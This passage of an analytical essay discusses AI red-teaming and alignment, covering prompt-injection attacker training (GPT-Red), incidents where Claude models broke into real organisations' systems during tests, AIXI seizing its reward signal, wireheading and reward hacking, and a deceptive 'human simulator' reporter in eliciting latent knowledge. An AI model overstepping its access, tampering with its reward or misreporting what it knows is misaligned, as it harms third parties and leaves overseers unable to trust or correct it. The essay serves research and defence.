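Mao and colleagues also ran the search without a separate "critic" agent, which regularly reviewed the findings with no memory of how the other agents had reached them. The success rate during the search barely changed, falling from 74.0 to 72.5 percent, but on new cases it fell by almost 18 percentage points. The other agents could find attacks without an independent reviewer, but they learned less from those attacks that they could apply to new cases.

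### What different searchers work for

Companies can use their own staff, hire outside experts, offer bounties for flaws, or hold an open contest. Each arrangement pays for something slightly different:

| Searcher | What earns the reward | What tends to go unrewarded |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Making the product better without holding it up | Findings that would delay a release |
| Outside experts on a contract | Completing the agreed work and satisfying the client | Flaws outside the agreed scope |
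| Bounty hunters | Being first to report a valid flaw | Failed searches, and work on underlying causes |
| Contest entrants | Scoring well under the rules | Attacks that the rules don't count |

An in-house team can see the design early and keep working on it for years, but its main weakness is that its managers may also be responsible for the release date. Outside experts have less to lose, but a client can still choose a lenient firm. Under the US criteria used to rate Multics, a system could earn a high rating only if penetration testers found no flaws in it. A vendor that picked its own testers would have had the best chance of passing with poor ones, so Weissman was right to stress that the team should be impartial as well as competent.

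A bounty lets anyone take part, and the owner pays only for results. But hunters have to consider how much they can earn per hour. Suppose a shallow flaw pays $300, and two hours of work give a 50 percent chance of finding one first. The expected reward is $75 an hour. If a deep flaw pays $5,000 but takes 100 hours for a 10 percent chance, the expected reward is only $5 an hour. Most hunters will look for shallow flaws unless the owner pays far more for deep ones. A bounty with no claims also doesn't prove much, because the owner may not know whether anyone looked.

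Open contests can attract people no company would have thought to hire. In NIST's competitions, cryptographers also had a professional interest in breaking their rivals' schemes. But entrants choose what to attack, and reviewers missed the flaw in HAWK during years of open review.

Owners can combine these arrangements: they can pay experts for a thorough search with a written record, and offer a bounty for anything the experts miss. They can also plant a few harmless flaws and count how many the searchers catch. The trap door in Multics was in effect such a test, and Honeywell's quality checks did not find it.

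### How instructions change what testers find

People who run a red-team exercise also influence the result through the instructions they write. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 past exercises and methods for testing AI models. Some instructions were a single sentence asking testers to make the model misbehave, while others were hundreds of words long and included definitions, examples and rules.

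To measure the effect, the researchers had an AI model rewrite five sets of instructions from real exercises. The new versions covered three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy), each at three levels of detail, for a total of 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 total attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A separate model judged whether each attack had worked.

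| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad / intermediate / very specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The type of harm mattered nearly as much as which model was under attack. In a statistical model of the results, a typical change in the type of harm multiplied or divided the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. The most specific instructions succeeded more often than less specific ones for psychological harm (22.7 percent) but less often for physical harm (12.5 percent), perhaps because naming a well-known danger makes a model more likely to refuse.

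The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the other figures in the table. The researchers didn't add or remove either feature themselves, and there were only five original sets of instructions, so something else about the sets with examples could explain the difference. The testers were AI models, and people might respond less to small changes in wording or ignore instructions they found unhelpful. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more capable model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

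A low success rate may therefore partly reflect the instructions testers were given. Feffer and colleagues want organisations to publish these instructions, or at least describe them if the exact text could help someone do harm. This seems a reasonable minimum, because readers can't otherwise tell which harms the testers were looking for.

### GPT-Red and its defenders

Companies increasingly train AI models to do the attacking. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI built mainly to find prompt injections. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and learned by playing against a pool of other models, called defenders. Each round of training had five steps:

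1. The training system picked a defender, an ordinary task such as searching the web or editing code, and a harmful goal such as leaking simulated private data. It also picked the place where the attacker could plant material, usually a single web page, email or file.
2. GPT-Red drafted an attack, tried it on the defender, studied the result and revised it.
3. GPT-Red submitted a final version. Automatic checks gave it no reward if it had broken the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.
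4. The defender met the attack partway through its task. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender earned one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. The training system adjusted both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of attacks, but with several defenders it learned to look for the particular weaknesses of each. OpenAI devoted about as much computing power to GPT-Red as to the same stage of training for its recent main models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

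GPT-Red beat a defender more often than the human entrants had in scenarios from a public competition. It also attacked a real vending machine that an AI agent ran as a small business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

GPT-5.6 was much harder to attack than earlier models. GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4 percent of the time in the competition scenarios. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent of one difficult class of attacks, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. It also resisted every human attack in the competition's data set, although one was at first wrongly graded as a success.

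But OpenAI used the same attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6 and to measure much of its progress. GPT-Red and the defenders also came from the same family of models, so they may fail to recognize the same kinds of attack. If GPT-Red never generates a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 isn't trained to resist it, and GPT-Red's tests won't include it. GPT-Red's success rate could then fall towards zero while GPT-5.6 remained vulnerable to that attack.

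As a precaution, Wallace and colleagues kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole categories of task, such as coding, out of GPT-5.6's training and used them as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50 and 89 percent of the attacks in these tests. This shows that it learned more than a list of known attacks, but GPT-Red had still written many of the test attacks. The human attacks came from outside the training loop, but they were a static test because the people who wrote them hadn't designed them against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red hasn't explored.

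Google DeepMind's results show how misleading it can be to test a model with a weaker attacker from the same family. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, three smaller Gemini models each had 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 4 Argon, and none succeeded in the main comparison. A company that had tested only with those models would have reported a perfect score, but Gemini 4 Argon's resistance rate was 87 percent when the attacker was a copy of itself.

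Two models from other companies, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each succeeded in about 3 percent of scenarios. They might have attacked in a different way, but greater skill could also explain the result, because both scored higher on a separate hacking test than the Gemini model they were compared with. A better test of shared blind spots would use equally capable attackers from several companies, alongside people who could see the design and try whatever they liked.

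### Private notice, repair and publication

Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. The delay keeps attackers from learning about the flaw while users are still exposed. Publication lets users check that the owner has fixed the flaw and lets other designers look for the same mistake.

Karger and Schell followed this order in the 1970s. They kept their notes in a safe approved for top-secret documents, encrypted their attack programs when not using them, and published only after Honeywell had repaired the flaws they described. But they opposed permanent secrecy. In their 1974 report, they complained that organisations were suppressing accounts of successful break-ins. They argued that this secrecy did not stop skilled attackers and slowed work on a proper solution.

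How long the finder should wait before publishing is harder to settle. In September 1973, an illegal message on an operator's console in Honeywell's own plant demonstrated a flaw in the 6180, but Honeywell didn't identify the cause until March 1974. A finder who promises to wait for a repair, however long it takes, gives the owner little reason to hurry. A fixed deadline, such as 90 days, creates some pressure but may expose users if the repair is difficult.

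Word of a flaw can leak before the fix is released, as happened with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Security researchers found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models and reported them to PHP's developers, who released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

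By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, so working attacks existed within five days of the fixes. SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), found no reports of mass attacks. The break-ins don't show how much difference the leak made, because attackers can also learn where to look by comparing the old code with the fixed code.

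A website is at risk from the moment an attacker has a working method until its operator installs the fix. AI can shorten the time an attacker needs to develop one, which makes even a vague leak more dangerous. Finders and developers can respond by telling fewer people in advance and preparing the fix before any announcement. But with a language this widely used, a very large number of operators still have to install the fix within days.

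### When a test reaches real systems

Security testers have permission to attack only certain systems. Karger and Schell had contracts that allowed security testing, and they first practised on a separate machine. They still crashed MIT's computer at least twice through typing mistakes while other people were relying on it.

AI testers can make much larger mistakes. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment and were told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed. The instructions also did not limit where the models could look for their target.

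Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six, across three incidents, had reached real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one incident, software that a model had published online ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. In another, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a company's application. At one point that model recognised that it was in an account unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

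Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In its September assessment, it judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The models' behaviour matters, but the testers had told them something false and relied on it as a safety measure. Blocking every outside connection and checking the block before each test would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models believed.

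Some tests need a live internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Testers who need a live connection have to restrict which systems the model can reach and watch it closely enough to stop it.

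Anthropic might not have found its incidents without another company's disclosure. On 21 July, OpenAI reported an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic began its review after that report. Nine days after OpenAI's report, Anthropic published its findings about break-ins that its staff hadn't noticed when they happened.

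## Whether AI safety is like computer security

Security researchers search for flaws because other people are trying to find and use them. An AI system that nobody is attacking seems to be in a different position. Yudkowsky thinks the two cases still call for much the same kind of scrutiny, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that searches hard for ways to score well on its goal will find gaps between that goal and what its designers wanted, much as an attacker finds gaps in a defence.
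2. Most proposals for making AI safe have so far turned out to be flawed or incomplete.
3. Some failures of a very capable AI would be impossible to repair afterwards.
4. Researchers should therefore presume that a new proposal is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack.

### AIXI and its reward signal

Yudkowsky's main example of a gap in a goal is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a number, the reward. It doesn't know in advance how its surroundings work, so it considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole model in one line. In simplified form, AIXI follows the plan with the highest value, where:

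- value of a plan = the sum, over every program *q* that fits the past, of 2^(−length of *q*) × (total future reward that *q* predicts under the plan)

The length is in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. A plan can include different actions for different observations.

No computer can calculate that sum, so nobody can build AIXI. It is still a useful standard because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent can expect more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted in this way.

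Hutter imagined that people would control the reward signal and use it to teach AIXI what they wanted. But AIXI's formula contains only the reward, and no people or tasks. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal from its programmers. Yudkowsky stresses that AIXI would then be following its formula correctly, not malfunctioning.

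Whether AIXI would try to seize its reward signal depends on its chance of success. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 per step, and AIXI would get *r* per step for *m* steps by obeying the programmers. Seizing the signal takes *k* steps, during which AIXI gets no reward. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*. AIXI then gets the maximum reward at every later step if it succeeded, and nothing more if it failed.

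- Obeying earns *r* × *m*.
- Seizing the signal earns, on average, *p* × (*m* − *k*).

With a million steps, *k* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.8, seizing the signal is the better choice once *p* is just over 80 percent. An agent with little power would therefore obey, while a more powerful agent with the same goal would seize the signal. The programmers would learn very little about the powerful agent from years of good behaviour by the weak one.

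Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that Hutter's 2005 book discussed the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. In 2012 Hutter still thought AIXI would probably not hack its own reward system, which he compared to taking drugs, because it would die and lose its long-term reward. That only follows if the agent can't keep itself running. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a capable enough agent would secure its supply of electricity and spare parts, which could mean taking control of much of the economy, before setting its reward to the maximum.

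### A reward for better compression

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls AIXI's failure wireheading, which means interfering with how the reward is measured. More often, the measurement works as designed but captures the wrong thing. Schmidhuber's proposal to reward an AI for compressing its sensory data has this second problem, because the AI could earn reward by arranging to receive encrypted zeros and then the key.

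Schmidhuber's proposal was a little harder to break than that summary suggests. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on his talk at that year's Singularity Summit, notes that he would reward improvement in compression, not the amount. An AI rewarded for the amount alone could stare at a blank wall, which is extremely easy to compress. Under Schmidhuber's version, the AI would get no further reward from the wall once it had learned that the wall is blank.

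An AI could get around this repair by using the encrypted zeros. Suppose a device sends the AI a billion zeros, encrypted with a 256-bit key. Until the AI has the key, it needs about a billion bits to store the stream. Afterwards it needs only the key and short instructions for using it. The improvement is almost a billion bits, and the device can repeat the process with a new key. Few scientific discoveries would produce improvements as large or as regular. Schmidhuber had dealt with the dull case, but the AI could still manufacture the data on which it was scored.

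*Position*, a presentation by Schmidhuber and Herrmann for a 2026 machine-learning conference, still defines interestingness as expected future progress in compression. That may be a good way for a learning system to decide what to look at next, but the flaw is serious if compression is the whole goal of an AI that can build devices.

### Why no attacker is needed

Scott Garrabrant's 2018 essay *Optimization Amplifies* uses two simple examples to show that searching for an extreme can be enough to make a system fail, even when no one wants it to.

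In the first, a computer draws numbers at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 only about once in 30,000 tries, but if the computer picks the largest of a million draws, that number will almost certainly exceed 4. If numbers above 4 stand for plans that score well but have disastrous side effects, then a thorough search will usually select such a plan, even though random testing would rarely turn one up.

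The second example concerns small errors in a goal. The computer draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the chosen number is about equally likely to be near 0 or near 1, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes almost no difference. With a million draws, the chosen number is almost certainly near 1 for 0.499 and near 0 for 0.501. The error of 0.002 in the goal therefore reverses the result only when the search is strong.

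Recent experiments show that agents can find this kind of gap even through ordinary training. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents with a signal that rewarded them for relieving simulated needs. Although the total reward from this signal was provably capped, the agents in both tasks learned to relieve their needs directly and left the task unsolved. They did worse than agents with no such signal.

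Unlike AIXI, though, these agents settled for an easy source of reward when solving the task would have given them more in every setting the researchers checked. The result supports the claim that optimisation finds gaps, but it doesn't show that stronger optimisation makes the problem worse. The researchers also fixed the problem by giving the agents a modest penalty for resetting their needs, which is a point in favour of trial and repair.

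### Is training an adversary?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the comparison with security is mostly misleading. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. The training process doesn't adapt to defeat a training method, so a method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time is close to a full solution. Pope accepts that some users are adversaries, and that an AI with bad values would be one too, but he thinks the comparison applies to such an AI only after something has already gone wrong.

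He also points out that engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model, or double its size, and it often works about as well or better, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol would usually make it useless or insecure. This is a fair warning against assuming that AI systems are fragile in every respect. But his examples concern average performance, and KataGo was superhuman on average while it was losing nearly every game to an attacker.

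The reply to Pope's main point is that training is itself a search for whatever scores well. Developers often train a language model with a second model, called a reward model, that grades its answers. If the reward model gives high grades to some bad answers, training pushes the language model towards them. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that exploiting the grader is in effect part of the training objective, and that the "adversary" may be just the standard training algorithm. The risk depends on the training method, because a model trained only to imitate human examples has no grade to exploit, but such a model also won't get much better than the people it imitates.

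Whether Pope is right depends on what "99 percent of the time" means. If 99 training runs out of 100 produce an AI with good values, that is most of a solution, as Pope says, although someone still has to recognise the bad run. If instead every AI behaves well in 99 situations out of 100, then anything that selects situations, such as a hostile user or the AI's own search for high-scoring plans, can find the hundredth.

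Pope doesn't think an AI has to withstand every possible input. Torture or exhaustion could make any person act badly, and we don't conclude that nobody has good values. He argues that an AI should be judged by whether it steers towards or away from situations that would corrupt it. That seems right as a description of the aim, but developers have to choose a training goal before they have an AI that avoids those situations, and at that stage it takes little effort to ask what would score highest under that goal.

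Pope's objection is stronger against the AIXI example. AIXI pursues reward by definition, whereas reward in ordinary training changes a system so that it does more of whatever came before the reward, and the resulting system needn't pursue reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* doesn't settle this, because its agents could practise relieving their needs during training, and training would have reinforced the habit on either view. AIXI shows that a particular goal is dangerous in a powerful agent, but not that training produces agents with that goal.

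### How bad is the record?

Defences against human attackers have done about as badly as Yudkowsky's second premise suggests. FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that it knew of no machine-learning system performing a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. The adaptive attacks on twelve language-model defences in 2025 fit the same pattern.

Failures are harder to count among proposals for giving an AI a safe goal, because people often disagree about whether a proposal has failed. AIXI is unusual in being fully formal. Yudkowsky remarks that when someone pointed out an implication of the formula, everyone could agree that it followed, and Hutter couldn't reply that he had meant something else.

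In a more typical case, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that AI should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that the happiness it recognised should reinforce its behaviour. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard later acknowledged that an AI might alter people so that they express more happiness. Pope doubts that the proposal would work, but he doesn't accept that Yudkowsky's objection refutes it, because the objection depends on untested beliefs about what training produces. In computer security, an attacker can settle such a dispute by breaking into the system.

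Yudkowsky's premise is also only that most earlier attempts have failed to be complete solutions, and a measure can fall well short of that and still be worth having. Some critics worry that presuming failure leads people to discard such measures. The image defence DensePure, for example, guarantees that no change below a stated size will alter its answer. FAR.AI reports that it was provably right about 77.8 percent of pictures under very small changes, and 54.6 percent when the changes could be three times as large, though still too small to see. The best ordinary classifiers got 91 percent of unaltered pictures right. DensePure is not a complete defence, but its guarantee holds for the changes it covers.

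Yudkowsky leaves room for partial measures, but he wants researchers to work out what an idea would actually do and which parts of it are still useful, instead of defending it as an answer to the whole problem. The presumption of failure makes most sense when applied to claims about what a measure can do. A filter that stops nine attempts in ten may be excellent for reducing spam, but it doesn't justify giving an agent access to a bank account. The Alignment Research Center's worst-case standard is stricter, since one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal.

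### Trial and repair

Software security, like most engineering, has improved through failure. FAR.AI noted in 2023 that taking over a major operating system remotely had become too difficult for most attackers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI to improve the same way. In a debate quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, he said that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way to add new terms to an AI's objective when it behaved badly.

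The essay replies that this works only if people notice the problem while they can still act on it. By the time a government finds an intruder in its computers, the intruder may be working against the repair. A very capable AI with the wrong goal could be in a similar position.

A comment below the essay lists several ways in which things might still go well without security against a much stronger opponent:

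- People may become more capable with AI's help, so that no system is ever far ahead of them.
- Each generation of safe systems may help design a slightly better one.
- Patching each problem as it appears may simply be enough.

The commenter doesn't much like the argument from patches, since it's unclear what counts as a patch. But they conclude that developers mainly need very low rates of failure, which is easier than withstanding an adversary. This seems to be the best argument for ordinary engineering, and it depends on AI improving gradually. The commenter says they would be much less optimistic if they expected a sudden jump.

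So far, developers have been able to repair the failures they have found. But when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time, and repair was possible later only because the damage was limited.

The claim that some failures would be beyond repair is therefore about future systems, and nobody has observed such a failure. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where it should offer evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, since critics say their work endangers the world, but they are right that the evidence is indirect. It could hardly be direct, because an AI failure that nobody could recover from would come too late to inform anyone's plans.

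According to a comment on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky believes that good theory would help a great deal on the first critical attempt, while trial and error without theory would help little. Someone less sure of this could still want a stricter standard when the stakes are high enough. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) illustrate the cost with a 400,000-line NASA program, on which the agency spent about $30 million a year to reach 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or about 4 bugs. At the usual rate of 15 to 50 per thousand, the same program would have had between 6,000 and 20,000. Few products could justify that expense, but an AI whose failure might be irreversible probably could.

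### Blocking attacks or removing the flaw

*Security Mindset*, a security practitioner's 2022 essay on two decades of software failures, describes yearly tests of one organisation's website. Every year the practitioner reported cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker put text on a page that visitors' browsers then run as code. Each time, the organisation added a filter for the latest attack, and the practitioner found another attack that the filter missed. The proper fix was to encode text before displaying it, so that browsers would treat all of it as text, however the attack was worded.

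Williams-King and colleagues compare current safety training for language models to older defences against memory errors, which make up about 70 percent of reported software vulnerabilities. Defenders spent decades adding protections to programs in C and C++, and attackers kept getting past them. Similarly, developers train a finished language model to refuse known attacks, and someone soon finds a new one. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go rule out most memory errors in ordinary code. The researchers predict that attackers will keep defeating language models' safety training until developers find more principled defences.

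The practitioner looked for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible in web applications and found them for about 80 percent. Many of these fixes took dangerous tools away from programmers, a kind of restriction AI researchers might not accept. The penalty for resetting needs in *Satisfied, Not Solving* belongs with the filters, because it makes one known route to the reward less attractive. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* calls instead for designs in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal and can't gain control of it. That would remove the whole class of flaw, but nobody knows how to guarantee it for an agent with wide access to the world.

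Lists of known attacks are still worth making. The software industry needed many examples of cross-site scripting, and many failed filters, before it understood the right fix. The practitioner fears that AI researchers will get few real examples of the worst failures, so they will have to imagine more of them and shouldn't stop at the first three.

Some of the practitioner's other advice applies more easily to AI safety. Development teams had to write at least three "abuser stories" for each new feature, describing how someone might misuse it. Teams did much better if even one or two members were good at this. The most reliable predictor of how many security flaws an organisation produced was whether its leaders rewarded people for preventing them.

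Security experts also tend to distrust complexity. Yudkowsky's example is the German Enigma machine, whose designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. The reflector scrambled the message more, but it also prevented any letter from being encrypted as itself, which helped the codebreakers. He concludes that safety schemes with many parts are less likely to work, and that a simpler scheme is easier to check.

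### An AI that doesn't want to do harm

Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with security fails when the opponent is far more capable than the defenders. Good security can stop a government from reading files over the internet and force it to send someone to break into the house instead. He doubts that people could build anything that would stop a superintelligence from getting what it wanted, or know that they had succeeded. If the fate of the world depended on an unhackable operating system, he says, a security professional should ask people not to let it depend on that.

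He thinks the first line of defence has to be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone or get around its other safeguards. Containment and monitoring may be sensible precautions in case that fails. He proposes checking whether the AI would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything, which he calls the Omni Test. If it would, the design is wrong even if the AI is currently too weak to act, because its designers have built something that searches for ways to do harm and are relying on the search to find nothing. AIXI fails the test because it would seize its reward signal if it were certain of success.

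Pope agrees that the aim should be to avoid creating hostile AI, and that no approach is likely to withstand every level of hostile intelligence. But he thinks good values are much easier to produce than Yudkowsky does.

Two variants of AIXI show what work on this first line of defence can involve. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that still wants reward but is cautious. Its designers scale up its rewards so that they are all close to the highest it thinks possible. The agent then has little to gain and a lot to lose from an unfamiliar plan, and it sometimes hands control to a trusted mentor. In the simplified calculation above, raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.99 makes seizing the signal worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 99 percent. An agent that was certain of success would still gain a little, so the design fails the Omni Test in this simplified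 form.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) try to entirely remove the incentive to seek power. Their agent learns from a human mentor, relies on the mentor less over time, and comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor would. Under one formal assumption, they prove that the agent eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward, so it has no reason to seek power there. A black-hat analyst would start by examining that assumption, how the agent behaves before it has learned this, and whether its operators can keep the outside world from affecting its reward.

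## Finding counterexamples to an alignment proposal on paper

Nobody can build AIXI and attack it, so an analyst has to look for its flaws on paper. The Alignment Research Center looks for flaws in alignment proposals through a game in which a builder proposes a way to make an AI safe and a breaker describes how it could fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies this game to the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows when the evidence people can see is misleading.

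### The vault, the diamond and the camera

Suppose an AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors, doors and traps for its owner to operate, and the owner can only watch the room through a camera. The system uses a model called the predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault could take, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly.

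Many sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The video would look just as good in each case. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system might get around those too. Christiano and colleagues don't want the owner to depend on staying ahead of the system in this way.

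The preferred approach is to get the information from the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has put a fake picture in front of the lens, then something in its calculations must represent the fake picture. This information is called latent knowledge because the predictor outputs only a video. A second component, the reporter, would read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" It is difficult to train the reporter to answer honestly when nobody can check its answers.

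### The five steps, and what counts as a counterexample

Each round of the game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which includes how the predictor might work inside and how the people who label the training data reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope training will produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
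5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible, for example by asking for more detail until it contradicts itself.

One person can play both builder and breaker. If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder has to find another training method.

A wrong answer from the reporter isn't enough for the breaker to win. The breaker has to argue that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better, which means meeting three conditions:

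- **The model understands the question.** It's enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved.
- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, the diamond has clearly gone. If someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years, people could disagree.
- **The model knows the answer is wrong.** The most convincing case is a model that correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

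Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, and they don't think they need one yet, because every training method they have considered fails in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew the answer. They also leave out some silly failures, such as a reporter that is honest except in 2022, when it answers every question with "banana". Ordinary ways of keeping a model simple would probably prevent this kind of failure.

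### Training on easy questions

The builder starts with the obvious proposal, training the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can tell what happened from the video and the list of actions. They label these cases, and the builder trains the reporter to match the labels, hoping it will also be honest in hard cases.

For the test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities for working out the unknown variables from the known ones. The two nets may have quite different variables. A person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag", while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

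The builder hopes for a direct translator, a reporter that converts what the predictor has computed into the person's terms. In this example, it would find the points that contain the diamond and report whether they are in the vault or the bag. The breaker describes a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

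| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the room | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it after obvious tampering with the camera | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could notice | Stolen | Safe |

The training data contain only cases like the first three rows, because people would label the last one wrongly. Both reporters match every label, so they get the same score. The human simulator scores higher if people make mistakes. For example, if they mislabel 5 cases out of 10,000, a perfect human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,995. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels are correct, since the problem is hard enough without labeling errors.

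This counterexample shows that the score doesn't distinguish a human simulator from an honest model. It doesn't prove that training would produce the simulator. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts a model in small steps to improve its score, and nobody knows which of the two it would find. The builder therefore needs a reason to expect honesty other than good performance on the easy questions.

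No real model is a tidy Bayes net, but Christiano and colleagues think realistic models will do something similar at least some of the time, and that it would be strange for a method to work on a messy predictor but fail on a tidy one.

### Giving people better labels

In the second round, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching, then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the case wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

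The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on everything the operator can try, because the operator's tricks use only ideas that people have. Where a trick makes the predictor wrong, both reporters are wrong too. But the vault's AI could later use physics that no person understands, for instance to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The thorough observer would miss this, so the reporter would report the diamond as safe.

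The proposal in the third round is meant to close that gap by having AI assistants improve people's understanding. The assistants help with experiments and explain the results, so the operator can use and label tricks that no unaided person would have thought of. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that the assistants are honest and try their best. An imitation of an unaided observer, however thorough, now fails on some of the training data.

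This time the breaker defeats the proposal by pointing to the resources that explanation requires. Gradient descent keeps adjustments that improve the predictions, even if no one could understand them, whereas people learn in steps they can follow. Training a model to predict how a protein folds may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why. If explaining everything the predictor knows would take far more resources than training it did, people will never learn some of it. The bad reporter then only has to imitate the best-informed people that the available resources can produce.

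The third counterexample depends on a rule that the builder's method must cost only a little more than training the same AI without it. Christiano and colleagues want this rule because developers would have a strong incentive to use a cheaper, unsafe system. The rule is reasonable, but it means the breaker hasn't shown that the third method would fail no matter how much developers spent on it.

In the fourth round, a computer searches for the better model, replacing people's step-by-step attempts to discover it. It searches through possible changes to people's own model of the world for the one that lets them make the best predictions with AI help. People then adopt that model and use it to operate the vault and label the results. The Center calls this imitative generalisation. If it works, people get the best model that the available computing power can find, even if they could not have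 discovered it through science.

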